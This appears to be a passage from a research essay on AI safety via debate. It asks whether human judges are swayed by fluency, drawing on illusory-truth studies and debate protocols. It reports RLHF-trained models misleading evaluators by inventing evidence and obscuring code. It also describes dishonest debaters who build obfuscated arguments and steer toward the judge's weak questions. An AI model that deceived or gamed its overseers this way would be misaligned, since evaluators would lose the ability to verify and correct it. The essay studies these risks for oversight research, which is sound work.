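In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

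The reading and programming tasks show why "fluent" is a poor name for what such models learn. On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes selected or invented evidence and argued consistently for a wrong answer. Inventing evidence changes an argument's content, so the model learned more than presentation. Its programs became less readable, which made them harder to check. Evaluators who approved these programs cannot have been rewarding ease of reading.

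When jargon or length affects verdicts in AI debates, as Liu and colleagues report for their detective stories, judges are not necessarily relying on fluency. They may instead be inferring expertise. That inference can mislead a judge who cannot check the content as readily as a feeling of ease can. The remedies differ, however, because plainer language should weaken the appeal of jargon but would also make a false claim easier to read.

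### Why more effort may not help

Psychologists who study persuasion have long argued that people rely on cues such as credentials when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments. Cooper and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman in which students heard a proposal for new compulsory examinations, supposedly from either an expert commission or a high school class. The source strongly influenced students' opinions when the proposal would not affect them, but students who would be affected went by the quality of the arguments.

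Motivating debate judges, by paying them well and asking them to take their time, helps only if they can tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran gave students a description of a new telephone answering machine, either from a respected consumer magazine or from a discount shop's sales leaflet. The product information was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. Some students believed their opinions would influence whether the machine went on sale locally, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

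Students with little reason to care mostly followed the source. Those who read carefully mostly followed the information when it was clear. When it was ambiguous, the source influenced them too, partly by changing how they interpreted what they read. They thought about the machine's features in detail, but more favourably when they trusted the source.

A judge of superhuman claims may be in the same position. If a step in an argument is unclear, a judge who already thinks the author is an expert may work hard to find an interpretation that makes sense, then count it as evidence and feel that they have examined the argument.

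Whether people argue for or against a claim can affect their judgment more than how hard the arguing feels. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people read six ambiguous news headlines and had to give either two or six reasons why each was true or why each was false. Finding six reasons felt harder, but the number of reasons did not affect how credible people found the headlines. On a scale from 1 to 9, people who had argued that the headlines were true rated their credibility at 4.92 on average, while those who had argued that they were false rated it at 3.65. A second experiment, with 135 people and a time limit for some of them, gave similar results. Even two reasons were fairly hard to find, so the experiments may have missed an effect that occurs when reasons come easily.

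Effort did help in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments when it made people notice what they did not understand. In one, participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only from a complete explanation, and then rated the explanation again. Averaged over both ratings, jargon made circular explanations 0.75 points more satisfying, but this advantage was 0.41 points smaller after the question than before it. In another, participants had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with the original explanation then fell by 0.42 points if it had contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if it had not. Jargon still had some appeal afterwards, but far less. Of the participants whose own explanations Cruz and Lombrozo examined, fewer than a quarter had used any jargon.

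## Whether a debate judge can verify superhuman claims

The second premise of the argument from fluency is that human judges cannot verify superhuman claims. This is true by definition for a judge working alone, because a superhuman claim is one that an unaided human cannot settle. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. But a debate judge has help from two systems that know more than the judge, each trying to show where the other is wrong. The premise matters only if the judge still cannot verify the claim with that help.

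### Three kinds of unverifiable claim

Sometimes a judge lacks a fact that they could look up. Most participants in illusory truth experiments were in this position, but they had to answer from memory. Someone who doesn't know whether the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia could find out in a minute. A debate judge with a search engine is much less susceptible to fluency effects on such claims than those participants were.

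Other claims take too long to check. A good programmer could check line by line whether a large change to a program works, but that might take days, and training an AI system requires verdicts on a great many such changes. Given only ten minutes, the same programmer may judge the code by how competent it looks.

Other claims rest on grounds the judge could not follow at all. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, may choose a Go move for reasons no novice could grasp. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that only a player roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge the move directly. A reference book or a few extra hours would not help the novice.

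Even so, the novice can judge the move by asking another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then asking for the best answer to that, and so on until the game ends. Then they count the score. They still don't understand the move, but they have good evidence about it, because two equally strong players have tested it. Debate is supposed to test arguments in the same way.

### Letting a computer check the proof

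A judge can also have a computer verify a claim. Suppose an AI system produces a long proof of a theorem that human mathematicians had failed to prove. Few people could follow the proof, but the system might also supply a version in Lean, which a computer can check.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step against fixed rules of logic. The program rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Someone who runs the program has verified the result in the sense used here, because the outcome does not depend on how the proof reads or who wrote it. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

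If the system supplied only an ordinary written proof, readers could not check it by running code and might miss a mistake as small as a sign error. A wrong plus sign is as easy to read as the correct minus sign, so readers can't detect this kind of mistake from how easily the proof reads.

A proof checker such as Lean works only on claims that someone can state formally. No one knows how to state formally whether a medical recommendation is wise, or whether an AI agent has described its own plan honestly. Debate is meant for questions like these, where a person has to give the final verdict.

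### Reducing a large claim to a leaf question

In the debates Irving and colleagues propose, the debaters keep dividing a claim until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. The judge never has to verify the whole claim, so the premise that judges cannot verify superhuman claims looks much less secure.

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. A judge can tell whether a single number is prime but cannot count the primes in an enormous range. To take a small range, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes her total, so she has to say how many primes each half of the range contains. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half where her figure is wrong, she divides that half again, and they continue until a single number remains.

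| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's figures for the two halves | True figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and declares Bob the winner. Apart from that division, the judge has checked only four small additions. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right figures at every stage, and Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds and still ends with a claim about a single number.

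Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a second debater, the same judge can confirm only answers that come with a short, checkable proof. Problems with such proofs form the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

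Alice's prose barely affects whether the judge thinks 15 is prime. In the log-odds model, the judge's knowledge contributes so much to this verdict that fluency cannot change it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method might work on a large change to a program. One system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer objects to a single step, which relies on a library of code written by others. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company is running a different version from the documented one. The judge can then look up the version instead of spending days checking the original claim.

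Decomposition might even help with concepts the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and after many exchanges the debaters agree on three statements about objects called functors but disagree about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who has never heard of functors may still see that the fourth follows, just as anyone can see that if all wugs are blickets and Tom is a wug, Tom is a blicket. Alice cannot then switch to another lemma, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

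Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they are uneasy too, because they don't know whether people are good at checking inferences full of words they don't understand. People are prone to belief bias, which means they judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of whether the conclusion follows. Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments also suggest that unfamiliar terms can make lay readers overlook a gap, which is what the judge has to notice here. Some reasoning may not divide into checkable steps at all. Irving and colleagues mention arguments that weigh many kinds of evidence together and arguments that depend on concepts nobody can formalise.

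A correct verdict on a leaf question also verifies only that answer. The judge of the code review has established which version of the library the company runs, but has not read the rest of the code. The judge accepts the rest because the reviewer, who is as capable as the author, would presumably have attacked a weaker point if there had been one. The method therefore depends on the opponent's ability to find the flaw in a false argument.

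### When neither debater can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that opponents often can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. They had been running debates between people on physics problems, with lay judges, and had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. No version of the rules stopped a dishonest debater from giving a long argument for a false answer in which both debaters knew something was wrong but neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

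They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. A quick test shows it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to find the factors, and nobody can do that.

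A debater can use formal logic to build arguments of this kind. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, only the second is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which assertion is wrong. The debater then defends both assertions in the same way, using new statements, and repeats this for each new assertion. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

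If the debaters send one of these claims to the judge at random, the judge will find it true 1,023 times out of 1,024. An honest argument of the same length would pass every time, so the judge can almost never tell the two apart with one check. To have a 95% chance of finding the false claim, the judge would have to check 973 claims. In the prime-counting debate, Bob saved the judge this work because he could always tell which half contained the error.

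Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might not be fooled by the RSA example, since the honest debater could explain that failing to find an error means little when the search is so hard. They found no sign that a judge could be helped this way in their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. The honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and its sharpest disagreement on a leaf question was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A lay judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such questions, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

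Debate may fail to verify superhuman claims because of how experts know things. Experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may rightly trust an impression of a shadow without being able to derive it from anything a layperson already accepts. An AI system that has learned from vast amounts of data probably has many such impressions. In a debate, it would have to replace them with a long explicit argument, and its expertise might not help it find errors in arguments of that form.

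Even a judge who answers every leaf question correctly may be unable to tell whether an obfuscated argument holds as a whole. One debater says that an error somewhere is unlikely, and the other says that there must be one. The judge must then decide whose assurance is more convincing, and presentation could easily determine that choice.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol to deal with this. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only states how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

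In the RSA example, Bob could give a probability of 50% to "no factor below X" and 50% to "no factor above X". Alice's argument needs both claims, so it fails unless she can show that one of these probabilities is too low. She cannot do that without knowing where the factors are, so she loses the debate because of the same ignorance that used to protect her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average without much more computing power than she has.

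The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every part a little. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,024 claims to be true, and Bob puts each at 99.9% instead of 100%. If errors in the claims are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound falls to about 36%. Alice may know that every claim is true and still struggle to show that 99.9% is wrong. The protocol therefore needs to assume that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A program backed by many overlapping tests can meet this stability condition, because doubts about any single test have little effect on the conclusion.

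Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that honest provers need stability but honest estimators don't. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the judge will reject the claim, but this won't lead the judge to accept false claims. They argue that the stability condition is sensible for human judges, because people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many vague judgments. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

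Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments. If an AI system's best reason for a medical recommendation resembles the radiologist's impression, the recommendation may have no stable argument, and the debate would then reject good advice. Irving adds that Alice must know the correct answers to the claims she divides the problem into. Barnes, replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol, admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Experiments have not settled the matter, since Irving considers those run after 2020 too weak to detect obfuscation.

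### Debaters who look for the judge's mistakes

Even a perfect protocol needs a judge who answers leaf questions correctly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate assumptions. No judge is always right, so theorists have asked how much judge error a debate can tolerate.

Researchers at UK AISI model the judge as an oracle, a box that answers questions without showing its working. They assume that it answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. To make a debate robust to these errors, they let one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would succeed even if the judge made the errors most harmful to her. If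 both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists.

The difficulty with the phrase "a fraction of questions" is that someone has to decide which questions count. A judge who gets 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong is 99% accurate on those questions. But debaters do not choose leaf questions at random. If training teaches a dishonest debater to steer half of its debates towards the 100 bad questions, the judge will be wrong in that half. If the debater learns to steer all of its debates there, the judge will always be wrong, yet would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions.

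Letting Bob overrule the judge on 1% of questions does not remove this difficulty. If designers measure the 1% against ordinary questions, all the questions that trained debaters ask may fall within it. Bob could then overrule every answer that mattered, and Alice would lose even if she were honest.

Judge hacking could occur without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever wins, even if the debater doesn't understand the judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims a debater can reach, not on the average claim. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries as a partial defence, but a jury will still reach the wrong verdict if most jurors share the same error.

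Fluent prose can't convince a judge that 15 is prime, but when a judge is nearly undecided, even a small effect of fluency changes many verdicts. A dishonest debater with a weak case and fluent prose would therefore benefit from steering towards leaf questions that the judge finds close. If debaters learn to do this, fluency could dominate the debates even though it has little influence on most of the questions that a judge could answer.

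Designers can read the leaf questions that trained debaters produce and ask a slower, more expert panel to answer a sample of them. The panel will also make mistakes, but systematic differences between its answers and the judge's would show where the judge is weak. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for studying judges with methods from cognitive science, mentions another approach, suggested by Buhl and colleagues, which keeps one debater fixed and trains the other to find flaws that a human judge might miss.

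### What a judge can do that a trivia participant cannot

Participants in an illusory truth experiment see a single sentence with no supporting reasons. If they don't remember the fact, they can judge the sentence by little except how plausible it seems and how it feels to read. A debate judge hears reasons, which can contradict one another or conflict with what the judge already knows.

Irving and colleagues built a game that isolates this ability. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can describe the picture and draw rectangles on a blank copy of it, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that it's an eye, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass.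 The honest player replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle. Each lie requires another, until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play.

The judge in this game starts with no relevant knowledge, so they would be very easy to mislead in an illusory truth experiment. They still reach the right answer by testing whether each story is coherent and checking one fact that nobody can fake. A game about cats is an easy case because everyone knows what eyes and grass look like. In a debate about unfamiliar chemistry, the judge has fewer expectations to help them spot a lie.

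AI debaters also allow a consistency test that human debaters do not. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. If the debater later claims to have meant something more convenient, its opponent can question the saved copy, which has no record of the later debate and so can't tailor its answer to it. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives its opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

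However, a capable system can invent a false but consistent account, and almost every part of an obfuscated argument will survive inspection. If Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory is right, repetition can also create a sense of coherence. A judge who evaluates a story by its coherence may therefore be relying on an impression that the debaters helped to create by repeating it.

### Whether judges notice what they cannot verify

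A judge who knows they cannot verify a claim can refuse to decide. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission, so that the debate ends with an honest admission of ignorance instead of a confident mistake. But this depends on judges noticing the limits of their own knowledge.

Repetition can blur those limits. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024), in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, ran four preregistered experiments with 773 people in total. They used the ordinary design of an illusory truth experiment, but asked participants whether they had known each statement before the experiment instead of whether it was true. In all four experiments, participants claimed to have known statements they had just seen more often than new ones. They also came up with sources for this supposed knowledge.

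Participants were also more likely to say they had already known a false statement was false if it had been repeated, so the effect was not simply a matter of believing what they had read. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that people have trouble telling recent information from well-established knowledge, and suggest that this helps explain why the truth effect is so hard to eliminate.

A debate judge can verify a claim from their own knowledge only if they had that knowledge independently of the debater making the claim. If a debater states something in the opening round and the judge remembers it in the last round as something they have always known, the judge will feel that they have verified it when they have only heard it before. The risk is probably lower for exotic claims, because few people will believe that they already knew the properties of a newly invented algorithm. The ordinary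 background facts that a debater slips into such an argument, such as a fact about lithium, are more likely to mislead the judge, who could have picked them up anywhere.

*The illusory certainty* found that people are also more confident in their truth judgments about repeated statements, whether or not the statements are true. A judge's confidence after a debate is still some evidence of accuracy, since Carro and colleagues found that judges who were more confident afterwards were more often right.

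Simple writing may have a similar effect to repetition. Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, compared laypeople's reactions to science articles written for the public and for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment of them. Popular articles also leave out more complications, among other differences, so the comparison does not show that fluency was the cause. The result may still matter for debate, because decomposition aims to turn a difficult claim into a question that looks simple. The judge's confidence is justified if the question really is simple. But the judge may feel just as sure when a debater has made it look simple by leaving out a complication, and will then depend on the opponent to bring it up.

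Warning judges about these effects may not be enough. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) report that people underestimate how much repetition influences judgments of truth, especially their own. A judge who has read about the illusory truth effect may well expect it to mislead other judges more than themselves.

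## Whether the debate format weakens fluency effects

The third premise of the argument from fluency is that judges still rely on ease of processing in a debate. Most of the evidence for that reliance comes from experiments in which people first read a list of statements without considering whether they are true, and nobody contradicts anything on the list. A debate judge knows from the start that at least one side is wrong, reads objections to both sides, and compares two debaters who may write equally well. The people running the debate can also warn the judge or pay for correct verdicts. Any of these differences might weaken fluency effects, and psychologists have tested something similar to each.

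### Judging truth from the start

The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect was 0.42 (95% CI 0.34 to 0.50) when the first task had nothing to do with truth, such as rating how interesting each statement was. When people rated the truth of each statement on first reading, the effect was 0.10 (95% CI −0.03 to 0.23), which is not clearly different from zero. The gap remained after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies.

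Psychologists call this early attention to truth an accuracy focus. Debate judges already have this focus without being told to, so this result is the most encouraging one for debate in the research on repetition. But if an accuracy focus works by prompting people to recall relevant facts, it will not help a judge who doesn't know any.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh found in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* that the benefit of focusing on accuracy depends on knowledge. In two of their experiments, 68 and 89 students first rated 100 statements for either interest or truth. They then rated the truth of 200 statements on a six-point scale and took a multiple-choice test of which facts they knew. The table shows how much repetition raised the ratings of false statements.

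| Time between phases | First task | Known falsehoods | Unknown falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rate interest | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| None | Rate truth | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| Two days | Rate interest | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Two days | Rate truth | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.17 |

Rating truth first removed the effect for falsehoods that students knew enough to reject, and made no difference for falsehoods they didn't. In an earlier experiment in the same series, however, it reduced the effect on unknown falsehoods from 12 percentage points to 5, so it may give some protection even without knowledge.

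Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that rating statements for truth on first reading protected people from the effect of repetition, even when they could not have known the facts. The statements were about products from invented brands, such as which nutrients a "Blofensir" product contained. In one experiment, 527 people only read the statements at first, and about a minute later they rated the repeated statements as truer than new ones. In the other, 519 people rated the truth of each statement on first reading, and repetition then had no detectable effect. The second experiment was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one Brashier and colleagues found for unknown falsehoods.

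Bell and colleagues propose that people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it, and later retrieve the tag instead of relying on fluency. People need to form an initial opinion to do this, but they don't need to know whether the statement is true. Tagging would also explain why Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no truth effect ten minutes after people had rated ambiguous statements. It does not explain why Brashier and colleagues' students remained susceptible to falsehoods they lacked the knowledge to reject. Perhaps a tag is easier to retrieve when it is attached to a distinctive brand name than to an obscure fact about a president. Illusory truth experiments mostly use claims that participants cannot verify, so Ye and colleagues' low average of 0.10 suggests that focusing on accuracy often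 helps even when people lack the relevant knowledge.

However, a tag that protects a judge from the effect of repetition does not necessarily make the judge more accurate, because it preserves whatever the judge first thought. In Bell and colleagues' second experiment, people gave slightly lower ratings to statements labelled as advertising when they first read them, and again when the statements reappeared without the label. A judge who knows nothing about the subject may therefore resist repetition only by sticking to an initial guess.

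The protection also fades. According to Henderson and colleagues' summary, Nadarevic and Erdfelder's participants showed a clear truth effect after a week (dz = 0.54, about half a standard deviation of the differences between old and new statements). A single debate usually ends long before then, but a judge whose verdicts train an AI system may read hundreds of debates over several weeks, and the same false claim could appear in many of them.

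An accuracy focus also reduces the effect of repetition outside trivia. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports two experiments with 575 people in total. Earlier exposure made news headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not to people who had first rated how true they were. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* extended the finding to people whose job is to assess online content. Without such a prompt, these moderators were susceptible to repetition, so the job does not seem to produce an accuracy focus by itself.

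In all these experiments, people rated each statement separately. A debate judge has to decide which side's overall argument is right, and may accept a dozen background claims without considering any of them. Repetition could increase belief in those claims almost as much as it does for trivia that people rate for how interesting it is.

Focusing on accuracy during the first reading also does little to counter ease that comes from something other than repetition. In experiments on photographs, participants judge each claim the first time they see it, and a photograph that provides no evidence still makes the claim seem truer. Well-written prose might have a similar advantage over clumsy prose, even for a judge who is thinking about truth from the first sentence.

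### When an opponent calls a claim false

Repetition can make a claim seem less true if something marks the claim as false when people first read it. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect of repetition was −0.18 (95% CI −0.33 to −0.03) for statements marked as false, 0.43 for unmarked statements, and 0.70 for statements marked as true. An opponent in a debate also tells the judge that claims are false, so one might expect the same reversal.

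But in the experiments the cue was informative because it came from the experimenter, or from a source whose reliability the experimenter had described. In a debate, each side says the other is wrong, so a judge who trusted every disputed claim a little less would trust both sides less and be no closer to a verdict.

The experimental cue most like an opponent's objection is a label telling readers that fact-checkers dispute a headline. Ye and colleagues report that this label had little effect in earlier research, while the label "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. Their exploratory comparison also found that labels did not reliably reduce this effect. Telling people that a source was unreliable reduced it by about 0.73, and correcting them after they had read the whole list reduced it by about 1.12. The ranking is uncertain because the estimates for labels, source warnings and later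 corrections come from only 5, 16 and 7 effect sizes. However, the cues that worked gave people information they had reason to trust.

Fluency may also sway people who know that a speaker wants to persuade them. Bell and colleagues showed advertising claims in a bright red frame labeled "Advertising" and claims from scientific studies in a blue frame. People who simply read the claims later rated the repeated advertising claims only slightly lower than other repeated claims, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.052). Whether 20% or 60% of the claims were advertising also made no detectable difference. A debate judge likewise knows that both debaters are trying to win, but might still believe the claims that sound familiar.

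An opponent can explain why a claim is false, which gives the judge more to assess than a bare denial. Suppose one debater claims that a triathlon starts with cycling. The opponent could reply that swimming comes first because exhausted athletes are safer on a bicycle than in open water. The judge can assess that reason without knowing anything about triathlons. A good reason adds to what the judge knows, so fluency matters less to the verdict.

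A competing account might also weaken the effect of repetition directly. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) cites Unkelbach and Rom's finding that the effect shrinks when people think of information that conflicts with the repeated claim. An opponent who describes a plausible alternative gives the judge such information. A dishonest opponent can do this too, but if repetition becomes less effective for both sides, the judge has more reason to attend to the arguments.

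A rebuttal has the drawback of repeating the claim it attacks. Rephrasing the claim may not avoid this, since Ye and colleagues found at least as large an effect when the second version kept only the meaning (0.63, from 16 effect sizes) as when it used the same words (0.36). Still, they conclude that there is less reason to worry about corrections backfiring by repeating falsehoods than researchers once thought. In a debate, the judge has usually read the claim already, and Hassan and Barber's experiments suggest that later repetitions add less than the first. An honest debater would probably lose more by leaving a false claim unanswered than by quoting it once to refute it.

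### When both debaters are equally fluent

If two copies of the same model write equally well, their fluency might cancel out. In the log-odds model, fluency affects the verdict only through the difference between the two cases, so equal fluency has no effect, however much the judge relies on it. This is an advantage of debate over consultancy, where a single consultant has no opponent whose fluency could offset its own.

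However, the two cases in each debate have to be equally fluent, and the judge becomes less accurate if the wrong side is more fluent more often than the right side. Suppose a judge would be right 62% of the time between equally fluent debaters, and one side always has a fluency advantage of 0.4. If the wrong side has that advantage in 70% of debates, accuracy falls to 58%. If the wrong side always has it, accuracy falls to 52%.

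Equally skilled debaters can differ in fluency because some answers are harder to explain than others. Suppose a drug helps patients with one genetic mutation, harms patients with another and does nothing for the rest. A debater who claims that the drug simply works has an easier case to write. If both debaters have 100 words per turn, the honest one has to fit the exceptions into the same space, which makes the text denser. A dishonest debater who is free to choose which false answer to defend can also pick the one that is simplest to explain, while the honest debater has to defend the truth.

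Sometimes the truth is easier to explain, and fluency then helps the honest side. A liar may need an increasingly complicated story to answer objections, as in Irving and colleagues' game with the photograph of a cat. Whether fluency more often helps the honest side or the dishonest side probably depends on the subject, and a designer cannot assume that the two effects cancel out.

Comparing the two sides could also make any remaining difference more noticeable. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, using photographs that gave no evidence, like the picture of a windmill beside the claim about Persia.

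When participants saw some claims with related photographs and others without, the photographs made them more inclined to answer "true". Across the first three experiments, the shift was 0.16 on signal detection theory's scale for response bias (95% CI 0.09 to 0.23), which would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to about 56%. In the last two experiments, with 602 people, each person saw related photographs with every claim, unrelated photographs with every claim, or no photographs. Related photographs then had no detectable effect (−0.02, 95% CI −0.11 to 0.07).

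Newman and colleagues conclude that people notice ease mainly when it differs from what they expect. Someone who sees a photograph with every claim has nothing to compare that ease with. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) suggests that the comparison between groups may have lacked the power to detect a small effect. That is possible, but the upper limit of 0.07 is less than half of the effect in the mixed lists, so the context seems to matter.

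The effect of repetition might depend on comparison in the same way. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 when the same people judged old and new statements, and 0.17 when one group judged only old statements and another only new ones. The difference was not significant, but the second figure comes from only five effect sizes, and its confidence interval, from −0.28 to 0.61, includes both no effect and one much larger than usual. The lack of a significant difference is therefore hardly any evidence against Newman and colleagues' conclusion. Aktepe and Heck found no effect when they tried to reproduce the effect of a sudden change in print contrast, which is better evidence that comparison does not always matter.

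If Newman and colleagues' result applies to arguments, differences in fluency could affect verdicts more in debate than in consultancy. A judge who reads one polished consultant after another may get used to the polish and stop being influenced by it, whereas a debate judge sees a polished case next to a clumsy one. Side-by-side comparison therefore makes it more important that the two cases are equally easy to read.

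Debate still differs greatly from the experiments, whose participants compared unrelated claims in a list and were told to answer quickly. A debate judge compares opposing answers to one question and may have plenty of time. King-Nyberg found some evidence that photographs matter more when people answer quickly. A judge who sees that one side writes better may also correct for it. An experimenter could test whether debate weakens fluency effects by rewriting the arguments of one side, both sides or neither while keeping the evidence the same, then repeating the test with consultants.

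### Warnings

Warning people that some of what they read will be false can help, depending on when they are warned. Jalbert and colleagues showed 282 people a list of ambiguous trivia claims and had them judge old and new claims twenty minutes later. Some participants were told that half of the claims were false both before they read the first list and before they judged. Others were told only before judging, or not at all. The table shows the percentage of claims each group rated on the "true" side of the scale.

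| Warning | New claims | Repeated claims | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 78% | 31 |
| Only before judging | 46% | 80% | 34 |
| Before reading and before judging | 53% | 65% | 12 |

The early warning cut the effect by more than half, while the late one did not reduce it. In another experiment, with 220 students, an early warning reduced the effect from 19 percentage points to 9, even though the students made their judgments three to six days later. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are telling the truth, and that a warning leads them to think of alternatives as they read. Someone who reads that cycling is the first event in a triathlon may wonder whether it is swimming. If swimming comes to mind again later, the repeated claim seems less convincing.

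These warnings worked for claims that participants mostly could not verify, which is promising for debate. But they made people less inclined to believe any repeated claim, and did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. In a debate, this would reduce the advantage of the side that repeats itself more, without helping the judge see which side is right.

Ye and colleagues did not find the same benefit across the literature. The average effect was 0.34 with an early warning and 0.44 without one, but the difference was indistinguishable from noise once they adjusted for other features of the studies. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, they could not tell whether participants had received an early warning. They also note that a warning may add little when people are already rating truth on first reading. Jalbert and colleagues randomly assigned people to the warnings, so their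 experiments are better evidence of what a warning does by itself.

Debate judges already have the equivalent of an early warning, because they know before reading that the two sides disagree. Reminding them of this just before the verdict would probably achieve little. Jalbert and colleagues do describe a late warning that helped, from a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg. The warning explained the truth effect in detail and gave specific instructions for avoiding it, and it reduced the effect of repetition without eliminating it.

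According to Jalbert and colleagues, instructions that stress accuracy reduce the influence of features such as print contrast more than they reduce the influence of repetition. If so, judges may find it easier to ignore a debater's neat layout than the debater's repetition of a claim.

### Paying judges to be right

Participants in most illusory truth experiments have no reason to care whether they answer correctly. *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) tested whether this matters, using 321 people on a German campus. Participants read 60 statements for a second and a half each, then judged 120 statements as true or false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 on top of a €4 fee. A second group gained or lost half as much per answer, and a third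 received only the fee.

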